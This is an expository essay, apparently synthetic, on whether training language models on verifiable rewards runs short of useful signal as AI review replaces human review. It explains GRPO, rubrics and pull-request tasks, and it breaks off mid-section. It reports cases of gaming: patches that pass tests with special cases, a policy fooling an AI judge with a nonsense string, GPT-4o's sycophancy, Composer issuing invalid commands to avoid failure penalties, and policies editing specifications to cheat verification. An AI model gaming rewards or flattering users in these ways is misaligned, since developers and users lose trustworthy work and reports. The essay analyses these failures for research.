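# Does reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards run out of useful signal as AI review replaces human feedback?

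## How models are trained on rewards, and where human judgement enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving its attempts at a task a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. The model being trained is called the policy.

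Until about 2024, the reward for language models came mostly from people's preferences between answers. Since then, AI companies have relied increasingly on tasks whose results a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a software bug whose fix must pass a set of tests. Some people in the field expect this source of improvement to run out. They argue that tests measure only part of what makes software good, and that AI systems are taking over the reviews in which people used to assess the rest. Others think developers can keep this source of improvement going. Judging between these views requires knowing how a model's answer leads to a change in the model, and where human judgement enters that process.

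### Preferences and checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from people indirectly. Most later work follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine answers to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Using comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the answers and no person reviewed them.

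Its scores have a definite meaning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, in which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward model trained this way ranks answers against each other and has no fixed standard of "good".

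Human labelling is the expensive part, because a trained reward model can score any number of answers at almost no cost. Labelling also introduces errors. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data 69.6% of the time, which is close to the best anyone could expect given that much disagreement. Systematic errors are more troublesome. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. A policy under training will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model.

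Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, gives two examples in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey. In the first, the policy has to find the sum of the primes below 20. It can reason in any way, and a script extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. In the second, the policy has to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the code must return the right values for inputs 0, 1 and 10.

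The team first planned to use the term "ground truth" rewards. Lambert explains that they dropped it because many coding tasks have no single right answer to compare against, only a check that many different solutions can pass. "Verifiable" means that a program can decide the reward, though it may decide wrongly. For example, a function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for those three inputs and nonsense for every other number would also earn full marks.

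Writing a good task costs much more than running a check. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training tasks. They heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and in rare cases $20,000. They compare these prices with an estimate from the company Mechanize that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A lab that buys a cheap, faulty task can therefore waste more on computing than it paid for the task.

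An automated check applies the same rule every time, so its errors are fixed gaps rather than random noise. Sources disagree about how much this matters. Lambert writes that most set-ups for maths and code do not use a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in these domains. Barber and Denain's interviewees were more concerned, and consistently named resistance to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the work, as the most important quality of a task. Lambert's view seems right for a maths problem with one numerical answer, but the interviewees have the better case for a model working in a code repository, where it may be able to look up the finished fix.

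### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most widely discussed algorithm for using rewards to update a model. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO rewards each attempt according to how well it did compared with the others.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the policy makes eight attempts, of which two pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. Next comes the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean. Two attempts lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

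advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. A failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (These figures divide by the number of attempts when computing the spread, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in writing the formula out. Conventions vary, and dividing by seven instead would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

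The algorithm gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt the advantage of the whole attempt. It then adjusts the network so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable in that context and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable. If a successful attempt tried three bad ideas before finding the fix, the tokens in those bad ideas also get +1.73, and only repetition over many attempts and tasks separates them from the useful ones. Two mechanisms keep each step small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain, and a penalty again discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

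Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare outcomes count for more. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. But if all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task. Such a task is saturated. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of fully solved prompts kept rising during training, and its remedy is to keep sampling until the batch holds only prompts with mixed results. Experiments are needed to determine how far saturation goes as models improve.

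This procedure is the same wherever the reward comes from. *DeepSeekMath* scored its answers with a learned reward model, and Gunjal and colleagues ran the same algorithm on scores from a language model. Replacing a human verdict with an AI's, or an AI's with a test suite, changes the information in the rewards but not the arithmetic.

### Scoring one bug fix

Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. A developer opens a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it. The change corrects one comparison in the date code and adds a test to check that an order placed on 31 March appears in the March report.

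Suppose a policy is given the same bug to fix. Anything that decides its reward is a verifier, and the simplest verifier here is the developer's test. One attempt only adds a special case for 31 March. The test passes, but the April report still leaves out the 30th. This is a false positive, a bad output that the verifier accepts. Another attempt repairs the comparison correctly but lists the orders newest first. The test fails because it requires oldest first, although the bug report didn't specify an order. This is a false negative, a good output that the verifier rejects. If the special case is one of the two passes in the group of eight, it receives the same +1.73 as a correct fix, and training makes the correct but reordered solution less likely, along with the real failures.

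A model judge is a language model used as the verifier. A developer gives it the bug report and the patch and asks for a score, say from 1 to 10. Because the judge can read the code, not just check its behaviour on one date, it may well spot the special case. It may also overrate a tidy patch with a confident explanation.

To make such scores less impressionistic, the developer can supply a rubric, a list of criteria against which the judge marks the output. Gunjal and colleagues sort criteria into categories and attach weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for a pitfall the answer should avoid. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. For the shop, the list might run as follows:

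| Criterion | Weight | Proper fix | Special case for 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes last-day orders in every month | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Reuses the shop's existing date functions | 0.7 | no | no |
| Explains the change in a comment | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Avoids hard-coded dates | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Reward | 2.9 in total | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The test alone gave both patches a 1. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall score, which worked somewhat better in their experiments than the fixed weights. They note that RLVR is a special case of this scheme in which the rubric has one criterion and a program can check it.

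*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team on rewards for coding models, compares verifiers on three properties: how easily they scale, how much of what people want they reflect (faithfulness), and how well they hold up while a model trains against them (robustness). Tests scale and are fairly robust, but they capture only a small part of what people want. Model judges scale and can be faithful, but the model being trained learns to exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are never enough of them. This classification is rough, since the same paper documents plenty of cheating against tests, but it explains why developers keep looking for ways to reuse human judgements.

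### Where people come in

Preference labels are the oldest and most direct way for human judgement to enter the training of language models. They remain in use, and Lambert notes that models trained heavily with RLVR still undergo a great deal of RLHF.

With rubrics, an expert lists what a good answer must contain, and a judge applies the list to as many attempts as training requires. The judging can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, in which 50 training steps cost roughly $12 in judge fees.

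An expert's knowledge can plausibly enter the reward through a reference answer as well as through a list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model on medical conversations with different rewards, then graded the results against criteria that physicians had written. The model scored 34.8% when the reward used the physicians' own rubrics, 35.9% when it used rubrics that a language model had written after seeing a reference answer, and 32.0% when the language model had not seen the answer. It scored 23.9% when a judge gave marks out of ten without a rubric. Most of the gain therefore came from having an itemised list, whoever wrote it, and a smaller part came from the knowledge in the reference answer. The same judge model was used in training and in the final grading, which may have inflated the scores of all the judge-trained versions.

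Users contribute judgement without being asked when they react to a model's output. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. That model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. To check whether the updates helped, the team looked at such things as whether an edit stayed in the codebase and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

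Reactions like these are plentiful but more often negative than positive. The Qwen team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, then had a language model label each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since people who get what they wanted mostly move on to the next task. The reward here already depends on a model's interpretation of what the person meant.

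Training on users' reactions can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company began withdrawing it within three days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. At Cursor, the training system discarded any example in which the company's model, Composer, issued an invalid command. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

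### Tasks mined from pull requests

The largest store of earlier human judgement for coding models is the public record of software development on the code-hosting site GitHub, where developers have described millions of bugs, fixed them, written tests for the fixes and argued over whether to merge them.

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used this record in *SWE-RL* without running any tests. They filtered it down to about 11 million merged pull requests, picked out bug fixes with a written description of the problem, and gave the policy the description and the relevant files. The reward was −1 for a malformed answer and otherwise a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the text of the policy's patch resembled the patch that developers had merged. Scoring takes little compute because no code has to run, but a correct fix that looks unlike the developers' gets a low score. This could happen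 with the problem in the shop's report, which has several correct fixes.

The alternative is to recover the tests and run them. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) presented 2,438 such tasks, all from 11 Python projects. Little more than a year later Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, had 807,693, in many programming languages and from over 52,000 repositories. They got there by automating the whole conversion, which goes roughly like this:

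1. Start from 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025. Drop those with very large changes or no tests, and favour those that link to a written bug report. About a million remain.
2. Have a language model split each change into the fix and the tests that came with it.
3. Restore the repository to its state before the fix, and add only the tests.
4. Have an AI agent set up a self-contained environment in which the software runs, and write a script that reports pass or fail. The script may call the developers' tests or, where those are hard to run on their own, a new test that the agent writes.
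5. Run the script on both versions. It must fail on the broken code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. If it does not, the agent tries again.
6. Reject scripts that merely search the source files for the expected text instead of executing the code.

The result is a training task in which the policy receives the bug report and the broken repository, edits the code, and gets its reward from the script. In the shop's case, it would receive the old date code and the complaint about missing orders, and its reward would depend on whether the edited code passed the developer's test for 31 March.

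No person takes part while the policy trains, and the reward counts as fully verifiable. Human judgement enters earlier, when one person notices and describes the bug and another works out a fix. Even a test written by an agent depends on the human fix, because it is accepted only if it distinguishes the developers' repaired version from the broken one.

These rewards leave out much of the original human judgement. Wei and colleagues collected reviewers' comments along with the code, but their reward compared only the final patches. A reviewer who made the shop's developer move the date logic into a shared function, so that the next report would not repeat the mistake, influenced what was merged, but a test about 31 March does not check for that change. The pull requests they collected date from 2021 to 2025. How much human judgement later ones contain depends on how many of them AI systems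 wrote and reviewed.

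## The case that the signal runs out

Tasks mined from pull requests let developers reuse judgement that people exercised years ago. The worry is that models will learn what these tests can teach while the supply of fresh human judgement shrinks. Several researchers and engineers have each made part of this argument. Assembled from their parts, it runs as follows:

1. Most of the recent improvement in language models came from training on tasks that a program can check.
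2. Models are using those tasks up. Once a policy passes a test on nearly every attempt, the test has little left to teach it.
3. The faults that remain are mostly ones that tests don't detect, such as bloated code, or a design that makes next year's change harder.
4. Models used to learn about such faults from people, who reviewed code and chose between answers.
5. People now do less of this, because AI systems write more of the code and also review more of it.
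6. A model's review is a poor replacement. It contains little that the policy doesn't already know, and it adds errors that the policy can learn to exploit.
7. So further training brings smaller gains, or higher rewards without better work.

The first six claims are empirical, and the seventh is the conclusion. None of the people cited below defends the whole argument, and some who supply a premise reject the conclusion.

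### What "runs out" can mean

The clearest case is a saturated task, where every attempt earns the same reward and so there is no signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck created by progress, because better models saturate more problems, but it also argues that models can still learn from saturated problems. Developers can see saturation directly in the rewards they log.

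A narrow signal, which correctly scores what it measures but omits something that matters, is harder to notice. The shop's test gives a patch that duplicates date code the same reward of 1 as a patch that calls a shared function, yet the rewards look healthy because other attempts still fail. Someone has to read the passing patches to find the problem. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL* that many important tasks are only partly verifiable, as when an answer meets some of a prompt's requirements. They score such answers against a checklist, which gives the policy more to learn from but can also reward incomplete work.

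The signal can also mislead by rewarding worse outputs, as when the shop's test passes the special case for 31 March and fails a sound repair. To detect this, a developer needs to track a measure of quality that is not part of the reward and check whether it falls while the reward rises. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a mild example with Dafny, a programming language that comes with a proof checker. Late in training, the policy's reward on its training tasks kept rising while the policy drifted away from what the held-out tasks required. That may be ordinary overfitting, but the paper is right that the reward curve measures success at satisfying the checking pipeline, which need not be success at the task.

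As the training signal shrinks, what remains can become misleading. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a reasoning model, traces plateaus to tasks that were too easy or practically impossible, or to faults in the verifier or data. It also says that small verifier errors can dominate the remaining signal as a model nears the ceiling. Suppose all eight attempts in a group repair the sales report correctly, but the test rejects one for listing the newest orders first. That attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, so the entire update comes from the test's mistake. A weaker policy would have produced some real failures in the same group, so the mistake would have had less effect on the update.

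### Who holds which premise

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has supplied more of these premises than anyone else, including the one about recent gains. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that AI companies got most of that year's progress by "chewing through the overhang" of RLVR, with models of similar size and much longer reinforcement learning runs. An overhang is a backlog of uncollected gains, so the word suggests that they will run out. Karpathy nevertheless expected rapid progress to continue. In *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, Dave Beckett (2026) also credits RLVR with most of the 2025 jump, but he builds on Karpathy's framing and adds no measurement of his own.

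Spending did move the same way. A product head at Scale AI, a company that helps AI developers train models, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This shows what customers were buying, but it is weaker evidence about where the gains came from.

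The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is and if a check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Karpathy's shorter list, in *Verifiability*, requires that the model can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

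Jason Wei expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that meets his conditions. The argument that the signal runs out relies only on the other half of his law, that tasks which fail those conditions will lag. One of his examples is Instagram, whose code takes a team years to write, though any layperson can quickly check that the site works. The example leaves out that a layperson can't tell whether engineers will be able to change that code next year.

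In a stage interview (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), Karpathy described code from current models as bloated, full of copy-paste and built on brittle abstractions, even though it works. He also recalled repeatedly asking models to simplify a small program for training language models, without success. He guessed that models' taste doesn't improve because "it's not part of the RL", or because any reward for it isn't good enough.

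AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asks how models can be world-class at coding competitions and still leave foreseeable bugs and technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes costly) throughout a codebase. He suggests that a model in training rarely steps back to consider the whole problem, and much more often quickly matches the type of problem to a solution. Both approaches earn the same reward when they succeed, so training would reinforce the quick match more often and make the general habit of stepping back even rarer. Patel worries that longer tasks won't fix this.

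In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel extends the point to research. Ancient Athenians rejected a sun-centred cosmos because it implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and nobody measured that shift until 1838. Scientists had accepted the sun-centred model long before then, using judgement and heuristics that Patel doubts anyone could codify into a training loop.

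Beckett, an engineer, concludes that the judgement needed to run large live systems isn't easily reduced to a reward function. His example is splitting a database across more machines while customers keep writing to it. The same step can be right on a quiet day and catastrophic during a partial outage, and its results may take hours to appear.

People have supplied that judgement to models for many qualities. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that tone or creativity is hard to specify as a single correct answer, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Anrui Gu argues in *Thoughts on Scaling Taste* that subjective skills still need well-chosen human supervision, and that adding invented checks to RLVR won't be enough.

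Beckett's account complicates this argument. He thinks preference training also fits operations poorly, because the only credible raters are the on-call engineers, who are expensive and see only part of the system. If he is right, models never learned much of this judgement from people's ratings, so AI review can't have taken it away.

The claim that people's role is shrinking comes mostly from working engineers. Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?* describes a developer's set-up in which several AI reviewers inspect a change before he knows it needs his attention. He says this makes it tempting to ship a change because the tests pass and the AI reviewer hasn't objected. But one of the AI reviewers also caught missing fields that he had overlooked in his own review.

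Karpathy argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that a policy in training will almost certainly find inputs that fool an AI judge, because the judge has billions of parameters. He said such training may therefore work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. In one run he described, the reward suddenly became perfect because the policy's answers began as ordinary maths and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge rated as certainly correct. Adding the string to the judge's training data fixes that case but leaves countless others. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes a less obvious version of the problem in training on rubrics, where the judge's scores keep rising while true quality declines, and offers a simple mitigation.

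Karpathy gave a related reason to doubt that models can improve by training on their own writing. Each sample looks reasonable, but ten samples are nearly the same, as when a chatbot keeps repeating the same three jokes. Training on too much of this output makes a model worse. This argument is about text that a model imitates, so it applies only loosely to verdicts, which only select among attempts.

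Despite this, he does not believe the signal must run out. In the Sequoia interview he said that nothing fundamental prevents taste from improving and that almost everything can ultimately be made verifiable. His example was a council of model judges for writing. This seems inconsistent with his 20-step limit unless a council is much harder to fool than a single judge.

### How much one attempt can teach

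Patel and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord have both made an argument that seems to give a mathematical basis for the claim that the signal runs out. They measure how much information a model can receive from one attempt, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A verdict of pass or fail therefore carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took ten words or a million. It carries less when the result is easy to predict. For a policy that passes with probability p, the average is

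bits per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When the pass rate is 50%, each attempt yields an average of exactly 1 bit of information. At 99%, a pass is expected and carries only 0.0145 bits, while a rare failure carries 6.64. The average is then 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits per attempt. A developer would need about twelve attempts at a task with a 99% pass rate to get as much information as from one attempt at one with a 50% pass rate.

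Patel compares this with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and sees the right next token every time. Learning the right answer carries −log₂(p) bits. For an answer one token long, the two kinds of feedback compare like this:

| Chance of a right answer | Model learns only pass or fail | Model learns the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |
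| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 bits |

An untrained model starts roughly at the top row, where a verdict provides almost no useful signal. Patel concludes that reinforcement learning can work only on a model that is already fairly good, and that developers must keep tasks in a middle range of difficulty.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord also accounts for the length of each attempt. He estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. Reasoning attempts at the time often exceeded 10,000 tokens. A model would get about 30,000 bits from that much text in pretraining, but at most one bit in reinforcement learning. Ord guessed that long agent tasks take a million tokens per attempt, which would widen the gap to about three million to one.

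These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, as Ord stresses, and the bits differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining is about details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, while a verdict is about the task itself. Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) supports this point with two observations. Reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps, which pretraining almost never does. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it information at every token, yet this works less well than reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation would work much better. Millidge accepts the other half of Patel's case, that so few bits can only adjust a model that already has most of the skill.

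A low ceiling also doesn't make gains slow down over time. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing per unit of progress, each gain would take more computing, but progress would follow the same curve. Gains slow only if the yield per unit of computing falls as training goes on, either because attempts get longer or because pass rates drift towards 0% or 100%. Developers can counter the drift by changing the tasks, if they have suitable ones.

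Ord's better evidence for a slowdown is the amount of computing that reinforcement learning needs. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that training needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning computing to match the gain from using 100 times more computing when the model is run. Companies could make such large increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are thin and that training has probably become more efficient since.

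The bit count also doesn't measure whether a verdict is correct. By the formula, a verifier that tossed a coin would supply one full bit per attempt, but the policy would learn nothing useful from it. If a verifier errs at random 10% of the time on a task with a 50% pass rate, each verdict still carries about 0.53 bits of information about the quality of the work. If the errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn the pattern. Millidge explicitly assumes a perfectly specified reward, which proponents of the exhaustion argument reject. The calculation therefore explains why there is little to learn from saturated tasks, but it has little bearing on narrow or misleading rewards.

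### What the argument cannot do without

The argument can hold even if some of its premises are false. If the gains of 2025 came largely from sources other than RLVR, RLVR could still run out of useful signal, though this would matter less. Even if developers can produce new checkable tasks forever, a reward that ignores maintainability still won't teach a model to write maintainable code. The decline of human review makes the problem more urgent, but old reviews and preference data remain available. The decline therefore does harm only to the extent that training needs new human judgement, for example because standards change or because a policy has learned to exploit a reward model built on the old data.

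This case requires both that tests miss most of the faults that remain and that a model's review can't make up for what they miss. If a model judge recognised a badly placed function as reliably as a senior engineer does, replacing the engineer would weaken the training signal very little.

A model judge can provide a useful signal without having more information than the policy. If the policy produces a good design in one attempt out of eight, the judge only needs to pick out that attempt. The usual reason for doubting model judges, that they have no information the policy lacks, is therefore weaker than it looks. Showing that the signal runs out requires evidence that judges choose badly, or that they stop choosing well once a policy trains against them.

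The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that skill gained on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks. If learning to pass harder tests also made a policy a better designer, a narrow reward would do limited harm. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning gives depth without breadth, and points to a DeepMind system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* disputes that missing verifiable rewards explain the gap in soft skills at all, since people acquire taste from noisy and partial feedback. Game-playing systems that learned from scratch are a poor guide to models already trained on large amounts of human writing, so evidence about transfer needs to come from language models.

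## The case that the signal can be kept up

Researchers who expect the training signal to last give two reasons. Some think checking improves along with the models, because a better policy is also a better reviewer. Alibaba's Qwen team is much closer to the view that the signal runs out, since it thinks every reward eventually stops providing useful signal, but that developers can keep replacing old rewards with new ones.

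### Why checking might keep pace

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Solving a sudoku takes many trial placements, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where recognising something is easier than recalling it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science, the question of whether a computer that can check answers quickly can always find them quickly too. It also cites reports of exceptions, in which models generate better than they check.

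In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an AI code reviewer they trained at OpenAI. They argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes only a few targeted checks. In the shop's case, the policy has to find one faulty comparison in the code and work out a repair. A reviewer that suspects the patch contains a special case for 31 March only has to run the April report. If the orders from 30 April are missing, the patch is wrong.

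Running the April report also gives a model judge output that neither its own weights nor the policy's contain, which weakens the objection that the judge has no information the policy lacks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model that could see the whole repository and run code was a better reviewer than one that saw only the changed lines. They use the same underlying model as writer and reviewer, so they expect both to improve together. Models can also write new problems for themselves, as *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes, so the supply of tasks could grow as the models improve.

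However, a better policy also makes subtler mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions with known answers in maths, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge the answers of all 15. Better solvers were generally better checkers, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty, but errors by strong models were harder to catch than errors by weak ones. With strong models answering, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model. All these models are now old, and the questions had definite answers, but the finding shows that a reviewer can improve and still miss a larger share of errors if the policy improves too.

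Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and gets 600 right. Its reviewer rejects 80% of the bad attempts and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. That makes 320 correct rejections and 30 mistaken ones, so about 9% of rejections are wrong. Later the policy gets 900 right, and the remaining bad attempts have subtler faults, so the reviewer catches only half of them. Now there are 50 correct rejections and 45 mistaken ones, so about 47% are wrong. To get back to 9%, the reviewer would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of good attempts to about 0.5%.

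Over the same period, the share of accepted work that is bad falls from 12% to under 6%. That helps a company that uses the reviewer only to screen code, but a developer who uses it as a reward would be training on increasingly unreliable rejections. Trębacz and colleagues accept extra false alarms in training to catch more errors. That makes sense early on, but the false alarms do more harm as the policy improves.

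### Monperrus and the end of human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, takes the optimistic view of AI review furthest. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he takes four goals of review from earlier studies: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge through a team, and keeping the team aware of how its code is changing. He argues that AI agents can meet all four at lower cost. An agent can consult the full file, the tests and the history of every changed function, then write a fix and test it. It can also explain each change to the team when it is merged.

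The usual compromise is to have AI write the code and require a person to approve it, which Monperrus calls a dead end. People can't keep up with the volume, so they approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. He would reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable, and changes that depend on requirements nobody has given to an agent.

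He also considers the objection that agents may not understand a system well enough to judge its long-term design. He answers that human reviewers mostly comment on style and surface defects anyway, so teams should protect the design through written decisions and separate architecture reviews. If he is right, training loses less when people stop reviewing pull requests than proponents of the exhaustion argument assume. But one of the studies he cites, of reviews at Microsoft, found that their main value was in spreading knowledge and making code more maintainable, a quality that tests tend to miss.

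Monperrus offers no new experiment. In a longer version of the paper, he acknowledges that without a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers, claims about which is better rest on proxy evidence. One proxy is the rapid rise in the share of real GitHub bugs that agents can fix on the benchmark SWE-bench. SWE-bench counts a bug as fixed when the tests pass, so the rise is weak evidence about faults that reviewers find but tests miss.

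*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Over 95% of AI agents' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had done something, explained conventions and discussed tests. Projects adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions and 16.6% of agents'. The agents' adopted suggestions also came with larger increases in code size and complexity than people's did.

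Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality because a maintainer can ignore a bot's sound suggestion without offending anyone. Agents have also improved since 2025. Still, the agents in use then were not serving all four goals. Monperrus's main remedy for defects that an AI reviewer misses is to require several independent agents, possibly built on different models, to agree before a change is approved. In the study, however, agents reviewed agent-written code in 928 conversations, and in 872 of those the same agent had also written the code.

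Even if Monperrus's case succeeded completely, it would not settle the question about training. He is concerned with code reviewed before it goes into a product, and the author of that code usually hasn't spent thousands of training steps learning what the reviewer accepts. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two uses of review apart for a related reason, which is that a policy that learns to score well on its training reward may pick up habits that make its code harder to review.

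### When nobody has written the goal down

Jason Wei, whose law ties progress on a task to how easily it can be checked, lists cases where checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

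Wei adds that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make checking easier. For tasks mined from pull requests, the developers who fixed the bug and tested the fix did much of this work, which is partly why checking takes little effort during training. Trębacz and colleagues similarly note that a check used in training can draw on extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description.

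When the goal is explicit, formal verification can check code against it for every possible input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) bases its reward on such a check, using a program that determines whether code meets a mathematical specification. The training still needed an audit, because a policy could cheat by changing the specification or by making the verifier assume what it was supposed to prove. Once the audit blocks both cheats, the remaining risk is that the specification doesn't describe what the customer wants.

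Most software has no such specification. The shop's bug report doesn't specify whether the date logic belongs in a shared function. If a patch duplicates that logic, a reviewer can't show the fault by running a report, because every report will come out right until next year, when someone changes one copy and forgets the other. Finding a fault is easy when one bad result proves it, but here the reviewer has to predict what people will later want to do with the code.

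*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, goes further and argues that checking a coding agent's solution used to be easier than producing one, but this is reversing. Producing a sophisticated solution has become easy, and reliably confirming that it is the right one is now harder. One reason is that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. The paper doesn't measure this reversal directly. Its argument is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because spotting a definite bug can get easier while confirming that a large piece of software is what someone wanted gets harder.

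### Replacing the verifier as the policy improves

The Qwen team's proposal starts from the three properties on which it compares verifiers: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. The team thinks most existing verifiers have only two of them:

| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | yes | no | mostly |
| Model judge | yes | yes | no |
| Human expert | no | yes | yes |

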